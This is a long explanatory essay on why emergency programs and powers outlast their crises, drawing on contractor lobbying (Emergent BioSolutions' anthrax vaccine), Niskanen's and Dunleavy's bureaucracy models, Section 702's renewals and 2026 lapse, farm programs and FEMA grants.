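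New agencies may be especially open to contractors' influence, because an office that lacks expertise has to get it from outside, often from people who are selling something. Before Congress created the Department of Homeland Security, the White House opened an Office of Homeland Security under Tom Ridge, a former governor of Pennsylvania. Ridge brought three aides with no apparent experience in the field, according to The American Prospect (2005), a liberal magazine that thought corporate exploitation was inevitable from then on.

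Contractors also give money to legislators, much of it through political action committees (PACs), which collect donations and pass them on to candidates. Benton Institute's *Intelligence Contractors Give Millions to Lawmakers Overseeing Government Surveillance* covers an analysis by MapLight, a nonprofit that tracks money in politics. It found that members of the House and Senate intelligence committees had received $3.7 million since the start of 2005 from PACs and individuals at the top 20 contractors for intelligence services. *Does a company's political power affect its success in obtaining federal contracts?* (2026), by economists led by Stephen Ferris, found that companies shift their donations toward more electable politicians when their own influence declines, which looks more like buying access than supporting a cause.

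MapLight (2015) added up the political spending of the Department of Homeland Security's five largest contractors in fiscal 2011 to 2014. They spent $107.6 million on lobbying, and their PACs gave $7.4 million to congressional candidates. The department gave them contracts worth $8.9 billion over the same period. That is about $83 in contracts for every dollar of lobbying, but the ratio doesn't measure the return on homeland security lobbying, because companies report one lobbying total for all issues. A defense company's total also includes any lobbying on fighter jets, taxes and trade.

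The shipbuilder Huntington Ingalls, a smaller example, spent $9.2 million on lobbying between January 2014 and September 2015 and gave $1.5 million to federal candidates, according to InDepthNH's *Tightened U.S. Security Likely Means More Funds for DHS Contractors*. It received $519 million from the Department of Homeland Security in fiscal 2015. The company had already risen from 26th among the department's suppliers in 2012 to the top five in 2013, as the Coast Guard bought more equipment while most of the department cut back.

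Despite the political spending, the Department of Homeland Security's total contract obligations fell from $14.8 billion in 2011 to about $12.3 billion in 2013. They might have fallen further without that spending, but no one can tell.

Contractors can also spread work across many states and districts, so that more legislators have jobs to defend. Military procurement has clearer examples of this than homeland security does. *The Lion's Share* (Ağca and Igan 2015) describes the dispute over a second engine for the F-35 fighter, which General Electric and Rolls-Royce were developing as an alternative to Pratt & Whitney's. After the Pentagon said it no longer needed the second engine, the companies increased their lobbying sharply, and the House and Senate disagreed over whether to fund it. General Electric builds engines in Ohio, Rolls-Royce in Indiana and Pratt & Whitney in Connecticut, so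 both sides had home-state legislators. The Pentagon terminated the contract in 2011. The paper also cites research finding that when a senator rises to a powerful committee post, companies from the senator's state increase their sales to the government by more than 20 percent, mostly when the post is on the Armed Services Committee.

### Emergent BioSolutions and the anthrax vaccine

In the fall of 2001 someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to news organizations and two senators, and five people died. The government began buying anthrax vaccine for civilians and storing it in the Strategic National Stockpile, its emergency reserve of medicines and equipment.

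Emergent, then called BioPort, bought the license for the anthrax vaccine from the State of Michigan for $25 million in 1998, three years before the letter attacks. Its founder, Fuad El-Hibri, told Congress that the plant's main job was to make the vaccine for the Department of Defense, and that when the company took over, regulators had already given notice that they intended to revoke the plant's license. The business was struggling and had one large customer, so the attacks gave it a reason to look for another.

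For a time, Emergent had a competitor in VaxGen, which had won an $877.5 million federal contract to develop a genetically engineered anthrax vaccine. Emergent responded with more than 50 lobbyists, according to a *Los Angeles Times* investigation quoted in Scientific American's *Anthrax vaccine*. CIDRAP's *Newspaper says lobbying helped sink anthrax vaccine* reports that they told officials that civilians were at risk without a stockpile, that VaxGen had not proved it could deliver, and that Emergent might stop making its own vaccine if the government did not buy some for civilians. The government could hardly ignore that last threat because no other licensed vaccine was available.

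The newspaper concluded that Emergent's lobbying campaign had damaged VaxGen's credibility in Congress and the administration. VaxGen also had a technical problem. In 2005 it discovered that an additive meant to strengthen its vaccine weakened it instead, and it needed time to fix this. The government canceled its contract in 2006. VaxGen might have lost the contract even without the lobbying, but Emergent was well placed to make sure officials noticed every delay.

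Emergent had no rival, so it could raise its price. The House Oversight Committee (2021) wrote to the company that the price of a dose had risen about 800 percent, from about $3.35 in 1998 to $28 by 2010 and more than $30 by 2021. In 2009 regulators extended the vaccine's shelf life from three years to four, so a stockpile of constant size would need a quarter fewer replacement doses each year. Emergent used the change to justify a higher price, and the government also paid the company about $30 million more for doses it had already delivered. The government spent nearly half of the stockpile's budget on anthrax vaccine through most of the 2010s.

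Buying anthrax vaccine left less money for everything else, including the masks and ventilators that hospitals ran short of in 2020. Robert Kadlec, the official in charge of the stockpile at the time, acknowledged this: "If I could spend less on anthrax replenishment, I could buy more N95s."

Emergent paid Kadlec's consulting firm $120,000 a year between 2012 and 2015, or $360,000 in all, according to *Preliminary Findings from Investigation into Emergent BioSolutions* (House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, 2021). In 2017 President Trump chose Kadlec to run the federal health department's office for emergency preparedness. Representative Nydia Velázquez said at a hearing in May 2021 that one of Emergent's business goals for 2017 was to have the stockpile, then worth $7 billion, moved from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to that office. The move took place in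 2018, and Emergent had lobbied for it, according to a *Washington Post* report described in The Hill's *House Democrats launch investigation into J&J contractor Emergent*. In 2019 Kadlec's office gave the company a ten-year, $2 billion contract for smallpox vaccine and a $261 million order for anthrax vaccine.

El-Hibri confirmed the consulting fees under oath but said it was "simply not true" that the relationship had influenced any contract. According to the transcript, *Examining Emergent BioSolutions' Failure to Protect Public Health and Public Funds* (2021), he testified that career contracting officers had overseen the awards under standard procedures. He said he had spoken to Kadlec perhaps four or five times in two or three years, and never while a request for bids was open. Republican members added that the company's Baltimore vaccine plant had won its federal support under President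 Obama. One of them said the Biden administration's head of biomedical procurement was fully confident the company had won its Covid contract on merit.

The investigators worked for the committee's Democratic majority, and they framed many of their charges as concerns or questions. They had a strong case that Emergent profited from having a former consultant in charge of its biggest market. Their case that Kadlec caused the buying was weaker, because the stockpile had been spending almost half its money on the vaccine for years before he took office.

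Emergent's Covid contract, by contrast, ended in cancellation. In May 2020 the government agreed to pay the company $628 million, mostly to reserve factory space for coronavirus vaccines. The fee was $27 million a month whether or not the factories produced anything, and Emergent's chief financial officer told investors that reserving the space cost the company very little. Such a payment is close to pure economic rent. Workers at the Baltimore plant then contaminated a batch of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine equal to about 15 million doses. Emergent's chief executive, Robert Kramer, apologized and said the government had asked for two new vaccines in one building in a matter of months. The Biden administration canceled the contract because the company had not met quality standards, according to a later staff report for the House Oversight Committee. Emergent said it had been "open and forthcoming"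 with Congress and regulators, WHIO reported.

The federal government kept buying anthrax vaccine from Emergent BioSolutions after the scandal. *Amid controversy, Biden cancels Emergent Biosolutions visit* (Buntz, 2021) reported that in March 2021 the White House called off a visit to the company's Baltimore plant and announced an audit of the stockpile. But Emergent later won approval for a newer anthrax vaccine, Cyfendus, and has since announced a $50 million federal option to buy it. In September 2025 the government ordered another $30 million worth, according to a company release that Quiver Quantitative (2025) reprinted.

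The difference between the two contracts fits Coate and Morris's argument well. Johnson & Johnson took over the Covid work. Emergent's anthrax business has few customers outside government, and the government had no other licensed anthrax vaccine. Having employees in Maryland does not seem to have protected Emergent, since Jamie Raskin, a Maryland Democrat, was among the members of Congress who criticized its executives' bonuses.

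The country's need for this much vaccine is disputed. American intelligence agencies last mentioned anthrax in their annual threat assessment in 2012, when they rated the danger from lone attackers as low. Emergent replies that anthrax spreads easily and kills, and that a stockpile is insurance against rare events. After the letter attacks, the government would probably have bought some vaccine without any lobbying. Emergent's influence is easier to see in the choice of supplier and the price than in the existence of the program.

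### What lobbying bought

One company's history cannot show whether lobbying generally pays, because there is no way to know how the company would have done without it. To find out, Ağca and Igan studied the rise in defense spending after 9/11, which was something like a natural experiment because companies could not have prepared for it.

The study compared the fiscal year before the attacks with fiscal 2003, the first year for which the Pentagon prepared its budget request after them. The sample covered corporations with federal contracts of at least $200,000. The study examined three kinds of connection: lobbying, campaign contributions, and directors who had served in the armed forces or had sat on another board with someone who had. It used contracts from agencies with no similar shock, such as the Departments of Agriculture and Energy, as a comparison. It left out the Department of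 Homeland Security because the attacks had affected that department's spending too, so the results concern military contractors and only suggest what happened elsewhere.

In the 2015 draft, defense contracts almost doubled in size for firms that lobbied or had politically connected directors, and grew by less than 10 percent for other firms. Other agencies' contracts showed no such gap. Ağca and Igan (2023) report a smaller figure in the published article: firms that lobbied received about one third more in defense contracts than firms that did not. The gain went mainly to companies with limited ability to support the Pentagon's efforts efficiently, and to contracts that received less scrutiny. If lobbyists had only told the Pentagon about capable suppliers, those suppliers should have gained most. The economists think political connections explain most of the result, though information may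 explain some of it.

The draft also argued that the connections must have produced the contracts, because no company could have foreseen the attacks. *The Lion's Share* (2022), a later working paper by the same researchers, concluded that a causal link could not be identified from the data. One difficulty is that, for the 2003 contracts, the draft counts everything a firm spent on lobbying in 2001, including the months after the attacks. A company could have hired a lobbyist that autumn because it expected a contract.

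Even a firm causal link would not show whether lobbying keeps programs going, because the study compares companies during a boom, when the Pentagon was going to spend the money on one company or another. A lobbyist can win a contract from a competitor without affecting the program itself.

*Doing More for Less?* (Ağca, Igan and colleagues, 2025) examines how contractors' lobbying changed after sequestration, the automatic cuts to many federal accounts that took effect on March 1, 2013. Congress had passed the formula for the cuts in 2011 to pressure itself into a budget deal. The formula spared some accounts, including much health spending, so some contractors lost a lot of business and others almost none. Between the quarters just before and after the cuts, the least exposed 25 percent of firms reduced their lobbying by about 12 percent, while the most exposed 25 percent raised theirs by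 1 percent. The difference was larger in industries that depended on government and where competition was intense. Firms that increased their lobbying won more contracts afterwards.

This lobbying could not have stopped the cuts, which had already taken effect. The firms most exposed to the cuts concentrated on the agencies that award contracts, while less exposed firms split their lobbying more evenly between agencies and Congress. In most industries, individual companies also did more of the lobbying relative to their trade associations. Ağca and colleagues interpret this as firms competing for larger shares of reduced spending, although they can't rule out that firms were passing on useful information.

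Olson's theory of collective action predicts that firms that each hold a small share of a budget will do little to defend the whole budget. A program can therefore have many well-paid lobbyists around it but few working to keep it. The Aerospace Industries Association, which represents aircraft and defense manufacturers, did campaign for the industry as a whole. It fought sequestration for a year and a half, but the cuts went ahead.

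## How agencies defend budgets and powers gained in an emergency

Contractors competing for shares of a budget may do little to defend the budget as a whole. The agency has a stronger reason to defend it, because it receives all the money and, in Olson's terms, has nobody to free ride on. American law restricts officials' use of public money for lobbying campaigns, but they can testify to Congress and brief its members in private. They can also answer its questions, and often nobody outside the agency knows enough to dispute the answers.

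### Niskanen's budget-maximizing agency

Niskanen (1968), in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy*, modeled an agency whose officials want the largest budget they can get, because pay, power, reputation and even the freedom to change things all grow with it. The agency deals with a sponsor, usually a legislature, which grants a total budget in return for a promised output, such as patrols or inspections. Suppose the sponsor will pay at most

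*B* = *aQ* − *bQ*²

for output *Q*, and each unit costs *c* to produce. The number *a* is roughly what the first unit is worth to the sponsor, and *b* sets how fast the value of further units falls. An extra unit is worth *a* − 2*bQ*, so the efficient output, at which the last unit is worth exactly what it costs, is

*Q* = (*a* − *c*) / 2*b*.

The agency instead expands until its whole budget only just covers its whole cost, at

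*Q* = (*a* − *c*) / *b*,

which is twice as much. With *a* = 100, *b* = 1 and *c* = 60, the efficient output is 20 and the agency produces 40. The sponsor pays 2,400 for services worth 2,400 and gains nothing. Had it bought 20 units at cost, it would have paid 1,200 for services worth 1,600.

The agency can do this because it knows its own costs and the sponsor does not. Friedman explains in *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets* that the agency exaggerates the cost of any smaller output. Here the agency would have to claim that 20 units cost about 1,600.

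If the emergency passes and *a* falls to 80, the efficient output is 10 and the agency's is 20, with a budget of 1,200. The agency is still twice the efficient size, but it has shrunk by half. If fear in a severe emergency pushes *a* to 160, the agency stops at 80 units because the sponsor has no use for more. It collects 6,400 for work that should cost 4,800 and wastes the difference. When *a* drops back to 120, the waste ends and the agency's output falls by a quarter. Niskanen's model therefore predicts that agencies will be too large, but not that they will fail to shrink.

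To keep its budget, the agency has to keep the sponsor's estimate of *a* high. In the first example, each point of overestimate adds 60 to the budget. If the sponsor still believes that *a* is 100 when it has fallen to 80, the agency keeps its 2,400 for services now worth 1,600. Niskanen expected officials to spend a significant part of their time on promotion, with their suppliers' help. He also expected them to talk of public "need" or military "requirement" as if a certain quantity were necessary at any price.

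The model depends heavily on the agency making an all-or-nothing offer. Suppose instead that a committee asks for a price per unit and then decides how much to buy. At a price *p* it buys (100 − *p*)/2 units. Above 50, the agency's total revenue falls as the price rises, so the agency does best by charging 60, the lowest price that covers its costs. The committee then buys 20 units, the efficient amount. A legislature that can ask for a price per unit and check the answer has little to fear from a budget-maximizing agency. Miller and Moe describe the agency's advantage as an "effective monopoly over information" about costs, and that monopoly is easier to keep in some fields than in others.

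### What the sponsor cannot see

The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz argued in 1984 that Congress can control agencies without inspecting them constantly. Legislators wait for complaints, much as a fire department waits for alarms. This works for a benefits office, whose clients know when something has gone wrong, but it works badly for a secret program, because people who don't know they are affected don't complain. In 2013 the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to a foreign surveillance law because the lawyers, journalists and human rights workers who brought it could not show that the government had intercepted their messages.

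Classified evidence gives an agency a second advantage, because the agency can release its successes and keep its failures secret, and legislators who have read the full record cannot discuss it in public. An official may keep failures secret in good faith, since disclosing a failure can expose a source just as disclosing a success can.

An agency also decides what to count. The Transportation Security Administration, which Congress created two months after the September 11 attacks to screen air passengers, reported finding 2,212 firearms in carry-on bags in 2014. The following year, a leak revealed that government testers had carried mock weapons or explosives past its screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The firearms count measured the agency's activity, and it could rise because screeners got better or because more passengers packed guns. Attacks prevented would be a better measure, but nobody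 can count them, and a year without an attack could mean either that the program works or that it isn't needed.

### Dunleavy's alternative

The British political scientist Patrick Dunleavy doubted that senior officials want large budgets. His *Democracy, Bureaucracy and Public Choice* (1991) applied Olson's argument inside the agency. Senior officials do most of the work of winning a bigger budget, while the new posts and promotions go mainly to people below them. Agencies also pass much of their money on to others. If an emergency office spends $20 million on its own staff and pays $980 million to contractors and local governments, its director could lose half the total without losing any staff.

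In Dunleavy's "bureau-shaping" model, senior officials use their influence to get interesting, high-status work in small teams close to ministers, and willingly pass routine work to other bodies, including contractors. Such officials would defend an emergency program's policy unit but little else. But a firm that gets contracted work will defend the program too, and the office may defend the firm in turn, as NHS England has defended the data platform that Palantir runs for it. Officials may also fight for a tool they like even when their own budgets are not at stake, as Pentagon staff did when they delayed an order to remove an AI supplier.

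Tests have found little support for the simplest version of Niskanen's theory, in which officials try to maximize their agency's total budget. Ronald Johnson and Gary Libecap found in 1989 that working in a fast-growing federal agency did little to raise an official's salary. In 2002 Julie Dolan found that top federal executives wanted less spending than the general public did in most areas, though they might still have wanted an exception for their own programs. Niskanen himself later argued that officials maximize the discretionary budget, the gap between what an agency receives and what its output costs, according to notes on adambrown.info.

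From 1988 the British government moved routine work such as paying benefits into separate executive agencies, leaving small policy departments at the center, as Dunleavy's model would predict. Oliver James found that officials' interest in shaping their departments helped explain the reform. But David Marsh, Martin Smith and David Richards interviewed senior civil servants and concluded in 2000 that the model overstated officials' role, because ministers had driven the change.

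Most of this research covers ordinary years, so it offers little evidence of how officials behave when an emergency ends. It does suggest asking what a particular program gives its officials. A legal power may cost almost nothing and still make an agency's work far more important, and Dunleavy's model explains better than Niskanen's why officials would defend such a power.

### The PATRIOT Act as a list of earlier requests

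The USA PATRIOT Act, which President George W. Bush signed 45 days after the September 11 attacks, widened the government's powers to search and wiretap. According to Higgs, the government already had the act's provisions prepared, but opposition from the public or interest groups had blocked them. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, for example, the Clinton administration asked for wider wiretap powers, and Congress dropped most of them from the antiterrorism law it passed the next year.

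This history matters for rollback. If an agency asks for a power because of an attack, its officials might accept that the need has passed. If they wanted the power before the attack, the return of normal conditions gives them no reason to hand it back. Congress did set 16 of the Act's surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005, but after a short extension it made 14 of them permanent in 2006. (It later ended one program built on the Act, the bulk collection of telephone records.)

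An old request can still be a good one. Some provisions updated laws written before email, and the Justice Department could fairly argue that the attacks had proved it right. But the department would have made the same requests whether the emergency had exposed a real gap in the law or had only silenced the people who objected to filling it.

### Section 702 and its renewals

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act grew out of a secret program. In October 2001 President Bush authorized the National Security Agency (NSA) to intercept some international communications without the court orders that the 1978 Act required. *The New York Times* revealed the program in December 2005. Congress then passed a temporary law in 2007 and Section 702 in 2008, legalizing tactics the administration was already using (Al Jazeera, *US Congress extends controversial surveillance power under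 FISA for 10 days*).

The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) compares Section 702 with the older rules, which generally require the government to show a special court probable cause to believe that each target is a foreign power or its agent. Under Section 702, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence send the court a set of procedures, which it can approve for up to a year. Agencies then choose individual targets, who must be foreigners abroad, and American communications companies must help. Congress moved the decision about each target from a judge to the agencies because messages between two foreigners often pass through American servers, and the agencies did not want to need a court order for each one.

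Congress gave Section 702 an expiry date, so its defenders have had to win repeatedly.

| Year | House vote | Senate vote | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 293–129 | 69–28 | Created, to the end of 2012 |
| 2012 | 301–118 | 73–23 | Renewed to the end of 2017 |
| 2018 | 256–164 | 65–34 | Renewed to the end of 2023 |
| 2024 | 273–147 | 60–34 | Renewed to April 2026 |
| April 2026 | 235–191 | Never passed | Three-year renewal stalled |

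The agencies campaigned before the first of these votes. When the temporary law expired in February 2008, the attorney general and the intelligence director told Congress that the country had lost intelligence because companies were hesitating to cooperate. Within a day they reported that the companies were cooperating again. In 2012 the intelligence agencies called renewal their top legislative priority. That year Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, asked how many Americans' messages the program had collected. The inspector general for the intelligence agencies replied that the NSA could not produce an estimate without itself violating Americans' privacy. In 2017, before the next renewal, the intelligence director again said a meaningful count was not feasible. Congress has therefore never known how many Americans' messages the program collects, though this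 collection is opponents' main complaint.

Officials also released examples of success. In 2017 they disclosed that Section 702 had helped them find a senior Islamic State leader, and in 2023 that it had helped recover most of the ransom from the Colonial Pipeline cyberattack. The best evidence for the agencies' case is a 2014 review by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, because the board is a federal watchdog independent of them. It had access to classified files, and in about 30 of the cases it examined, Section 702 had revealed terrorists or plots previously unknown to the government.

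The opponents mostly accept surveillance of foreigners, but they object that the FBI can search by name, without a warrant, through Americans' messages that the program picks up along the way. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, wants a judge to approve each such search. In an opinion that became public in 2023, the surveillance court described more than 278,000 improper FBI searches, including searches for people arrested at protests and for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The FBI's director at the time, Christopher Wray, argued that a warrant rule would amount to a ban, because agents often search before they have enough evidence for a warrant. The dispute is about those early searches, and the watchdog's 30 cases don't settle it, since finding a foreign terrorist doesn't require searching for an American. In 2023 a narrow majority of the watchdog's members recommended court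 approval for searches for Americans.

A House amendment to require warrants under a surveillance law failed in a 212–212 vote in 2024, according to Proton, a company that sells encrypted email. Congress instead made 56 changes to the law, according to CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain* (2026), which reported that supporters and critics disagreed about what the resulting numbers showed.

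### The lapse of 2026

Before Section 702 was due to lapse in 2026, the government claimed that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relied on it (McDaniel 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*). The intelligence agencies write the briefing, choose what goes into it and calculate the figure themselves. The figure shows that they use the program heavily, but not how much they could learn with individual court orders or how much a warrant rule for searches about Americans would hinder them.

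As a candidate in 2024, President Trump told Republicans to "KILL FISA". In 2026 he wanted to extend the law for 18 months without changes, and cited the military operations in Iran (Bloomberg Government, *Congress Leaves Contentious Spy Law on the Brink of Expiration*, 2026). On the night of April 16, about 20 House Republicans joined most Democrats to reject both that extension and a five-year renewal (PBS, 2026). Congress passed a ten-day extension instead. On April 29 the House approved a three-year renewal, with 42 Democrats in favor and 22 Republicans against (Michigan Public, *House extends a controversial spy tool, but Senate path is unclear*, 2026). The Senate did not pass it, so both chambers agreed to extend the law for six more weeks.

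In March the surveillance court approved the program for another year, but Wyden said its classified opinion also found "major compliance problems". CyberScoop reported that the Justice Department appealed because the ruling blocked it from using certain tools to analyze communications. Wyden let the six-week extension through in return for a deal to release the opinion within 15 days, according to Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026). As of June 22, the Congressional Research Service could find no sign that the government had published it.

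The renewal then failed for a reason unrelated to the program's value. Democratic support collapsed after Trump picked Bill Pulte, a housing finance official and loyalist, to run the intelligence agencies temporarily. Senate Republican leader John Thune warned in a speech published by his office that the program "will go dark". On June 11 the House rejected another short extension, with 19 Republicans and all but seven Democrats voting against it, according to Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026). Section 702 expired the next day.

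Section 702 surveillance continued after the lapse because the 2008 law lets existing court orders run their course, which allows the agencies to keep collecting until March 17, 2027. Companies might refuse to cooperate, but in 2008 the surveillance court held that directives issued under a temporary surveillance law stayed in force after that law had expired. By July the alarm had faded. Derrick Van Orden, a Wisconsin Republican, told Roll Call that the program was "sort of dark, it's not really dark". The lapse has shown that the warnings about an immediate blackout were wrong, and that opponents can win a vote on a power without yet taking it away from the agencies. Because collection has continued, the lapse has not tested whether the country can manage without Section 702.

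A week before the expiry, two Republican committee chairmen, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, asked the administration to identify the targets it might lose and other ways to watch them, and to draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary. If the president signed it, the surveillance could continue in some form after its defenders had lost in Congress.

The November elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January, but the power's allies include senior Democrats. Jim Himes, who is in line to lead the House Intelligence Committee, wants to renew Section 702 before the new Congress arrives because after that it would be "a very different 702", according to *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026). Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, suggested attaching the renewal to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes.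 Congress did the same in December 2023 to extend the program until the following April.

As of November 20, Congress had not renewed Section 702. Wyden, who opposes renewing it this year without major reforms, told Sledge that real reform had never felt so close (*Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026). If Congress does nothing, the agencies will generally need a separate court order for each target once the existing orders expire in March.

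## How people and local governments that receive the money defend it

Most defenders of the surveillance law are officials, because it gives ordinary people nothing they would miss. Other emergency programs pay farmers, patients or cities. By Olson's reasoning, such large groups should be hard to organize, but a program can give them a reason and the means to organize.

### How a program builds its own support

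Policy feedback is the effect of policies on politics, the reverse of how political scientists long viewed the relationship. Paul Pierson's review of the research, *When Effect Becomes Cause* (1993), describes policies as affecting politics in two ways, by giving people resources and incentives and by giving them information that shapes how they understand politics.

Beneficiaries may organize simply because they have money to protect. After Congress made the pensions of Civil War veterans more generous, the veterans organized to demand further increases. A policy can also help a group overcome free riding, in which people benefit from lobbying without contributing to it. Swedish unions administered unemployment insurance, which gave workers a personal reason to join one. AARP, the American lobby for older people, sells insurance for costs not covered by Medicare, the federal health program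 for people aged 65 and over. In Olson's terms, lobbying is a by-product of these services, which government policy made possible.

People also plan their lives around a policy. Suppose a worker pays $6,000 a year into Social Security, the federal pension system, and the government immediately pays it to a retiree. If Congress told workers to save for their own old age instead, this worker would have to save $6,000 and still pay another $6,000 for current pensioners, who had counted on the money. Pierson calls this the double-payment problem and thinks it ruled out any large privatization under Ronald Reagan. In Britain, the state pension linked to earnings was much newer, so Margaret Thatcher could shift people toward private pensions. A program's age can therefore protect it even if its recipients never lobby.

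People are more likely to defend a benefit they notice. A pensioner who gets a monthly payment knows whom to blame if it shrinks, but someone whose insurer receives a subsidy on their behalf may not know the subsidy exists.

Policy feedback can also create opponents. American regulations of the early 1970s applied to many industries at once, which led companies that had little else in common to lobby together against them. Pierson also warned that although examples of feedback were easy to find, nobody knew how common it was or when to expect it.

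### The farm program's new partners

Hanke and Higgs (2001) point out in *Wake Up to the Law of the Ratchet* that the title of the Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933 called it an act "to relieve the existing national economic emergency". Crop prices had collapsed, and the government paid farmers to plant less. The Supreme Court struck down the scheme in January 1936. Within two months Congress passed a replacement that paid farmers to take land out of the same surplus crops, this time to conserve soil.

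The design of farm programs influenced who would defend them. Pierson cites a comparison by Margaret Weir and Theda Skocpol of farm policy in Sweden and the United States. Sweden supported prices without limiting production, which appealed to small farmers and helped ally them with urban workers. The American program united large southern cotton growers with the better-off corn and wheat farmers of the Midwest. Their organization, the American Farm Bureau Federation, became very influential in Congress and often opposed the plans of urban liberals. Olson even wrote that the government had created the Farm Bureau.

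The United States had 6.8 million farms in 1935 and has fewer than 2 million today, so farmers needed allies. Under a 1954 law, the government sent surplus crops abroad as aid. In 1964 rural members of the House of Representatives backed food stamps, which help poor families buy groceries, while urban members backed support for wheat and cotton. Congress put food stamps and crop supports into a single farm bill in 1973. In 1985 it began paying farmers to take easily eroded land out of production for ten years or more, which gave conservation groups a stake in farm programs too.

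Hanke and Higgs describe this widening as a way to satisfy other interest groups, including "conservationists, nutritionists and friends of the third world". This fairly describes how farm bills win votes, but food stamps would help poor families even if they did nothing for farmers. By 2023 food stamps made up about four-fifths of the farm bill's projected spending.

In 1996, when crop prices were high, Congress tried to reduce crop support by replacing much of the old system with fixed payments that were due to shrink over seven years. Prices soon fell, and Congress approved emergency aid every year from 1998 to 2001. The 2002 farm law kept the fixed payments and added others that rose when prices fell.

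In June 2013 the House defeated a farm bill by 234 votes to 195. Its Republican leaders then passed the farm provisions without food stamps, by 216 to 208, but the 2014 law reunited them. That law also ended fixed payments to farmers, but it expanded crop insurance and created new payments for when prices or revenue fell.

The alliance between supporters of farm programs and supporters of food stamps weakened in 2025. A budget law that Republicans passed without Democratic votes raised the guaranteed prices for major crops and cut about $187 billion from food stamps over ten years. Crop growers got their increase without the help of food stamp supporters, so urban members of Congress now have less reason to vote for the next farm bill.

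In February 2026 the Department of Agriculture forecast that farmers would receive about $44 billion in direct payments that year, more than a quarter of their forecast net income. The total includes one-time aid, so it is not typical. Japan and the countries of the European Union also support their farmers heavily, which suggests that rich countries tend to help farmers with or without an American-style emergency act. The events of 1933 may therefore better explain the form American support takes than why it exists.

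### Cities and police against FEMA

After the September 11 attacks, Congress gave states and cities money to prepare for terrorism through a growing number of separate grants. Some went to states and others to large cities, ports, transit systems or nonprofit organizations. Appropriations were $3.5 billion in fiscal 2004 and almost the same in 2009, but only $1.4 billion in 2013, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Homeland Security Preparedness Grants* (2016).

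The administration proposed merging six infrastructure grants in its budget request for fiscal 2006, but Congress kept funding them separately, according to an older Congressional Research Service report. In the request for fiscal 2013, FEMA, which runs the grants, proposed merging 16 programs (some officials counted 18) into a single National Preparedness Grant Program.

FEMA explained its reasons for the merger in written answers to Congress, printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Stakeholder Assessments of the Administration's National Preparedness Grant Program Proposal* (2014). It said that port grants had to be spent in ports even if a port had no remaining security needs, and that ports and transit agencies had little reason to plan with their states because they had their own money. Under the merger, states would assess their risks and submit one application covering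 everyone, and FEMA would have fewer grants to award and fewer recipients to monitor. An earlier review by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, gave FEMA some support by finding that four of the largest programs overlapped, paid for similar training and equipment, and risked funding the same work twice.

The National League of Cities objected to the proposed merger of homeland security grants mainly because local governments would lose control of the money. Existing rules required states to pass more than 80 percent of most of these funds to local governments, and the League warned that under the merger states would keep that money and decide how to distribute it. The League and its allies wrote repeatedly to Congress and FEMA. In May 2012 the appropriations committees of both chambers rejected the merger. Senator Mary Landrieu of Louisiana, who led the Senate's subcommittee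 on homeland security spending, said the proposal lacked detail and that "major stakeholders wrote to us asking us not to include these reforms", according to DavisLogic's *Congressional Appropriators Side with Local Stakeholders, First Responders on Homeland Security Grants* (2012).

Police groups defended their guaranteed share of the money. Recipients of the main state and city grants had to spend at least 25 percent on preventing terrorism through law enforcement, and the proposed merger would have abolished that rule. In a joint letter in April 2014, four associations of police chiefs and sheriffs admitted that some states did not use the money properly, but wanted stricter enforcement of the rule and suggested a separate police grant at least as large as that share. The association for fusion centers, where federal and local agencies share intelligence, also asked Congress to keep the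 25 percent rule.

Fire services also opposed the merger, though FEMA had left the main grants for fire departments out of it. Caynon (2012), testifying to House appropriators on behalf of firefighters, mainly demanded that Congress not cut homeland security money for state and local governments.

FEMA changed the plan after these complaints. By 2014 it had restored the 80 percent rule for local governments and held calls or meetings with more than 20 associations, but it would not restore the police share. Congress rejected the merger for fiscal 2013 and 2014, and a third version for 2015. The Congressional Research Service reports that spending laws also barred FEMA from creating the new program, or anything similar, without explicit permission from Congress.

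Local officials and their allies defended an emergency program's structure against the agency that ran it. Dunleavy's model offers one explanation for why FEMA wanted the merger, which would have moved much of the routine work of choosing projects from FEMA to the states. Niskanen's model fits less well, because an agency trying to maximize its budget would be unlikely to ask for a single grant of $1.04 billion, as FEMA did for 2015, when Congress was already providing more for the separate programs.

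The recipients disagreed about the merger. State governments stood to gain control, and the National Governors Association's *Homeland Security Grant Reform*, a letter to the committees in charge, called it "a good first step", though the governors had concerns about parts of it. Kris Eide, Minnesota's emergency management director, testified in favor of an overhaul on behalf of the governors and the National Emergency Management Association. Those who feared losing money influenced the outcome more than those who hoped to gain control, as Higgs would expect. But FEMA also helped the opponents by announcing the first version without consulting the recipients and sending no draft law for two years. Members of Congress would have had good reason to refuse even if no mayor had complained.

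Recipients kept their separate grants, but the grants lost most of their value. In May 2024, associations of local officials and first responders protested that Congress had cut FEMA's grant programs by 9 percent (*Grants Cuts Coalition Letter*, 2024). The Congressional Research Service's *State and Local Homeland Security* (2026) counts 12 programs that received about $1.7 billion in fiscal 2025, roughly 70 percent less than in 2004 after inflation. A mayor can explain the loss of a port grant to local voters more easily than a fall in the national total. Homeland security contractors similarly fought harder over shares of the budget than over its size.

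When the Trump administration delayed the 2025 grants, states and cities again worked together to press for the money. The National Emergency Management Association (2025), which had favored an overhaul in 2014, joined 11 other groups, including those representing cities and counties, in a letter. They argued that the grants helped the country deal with threats from foreign states, although Congress had created most of them to deal with terrorism. FEMA then opened applications for most of the grants in July 2025. Separately, Police1, a news site for police officers, cited a CNN report that FEMA was proposing nearly $1 billion in cuts that would end funding for more than half of its emergency management and homeland security grant programs.

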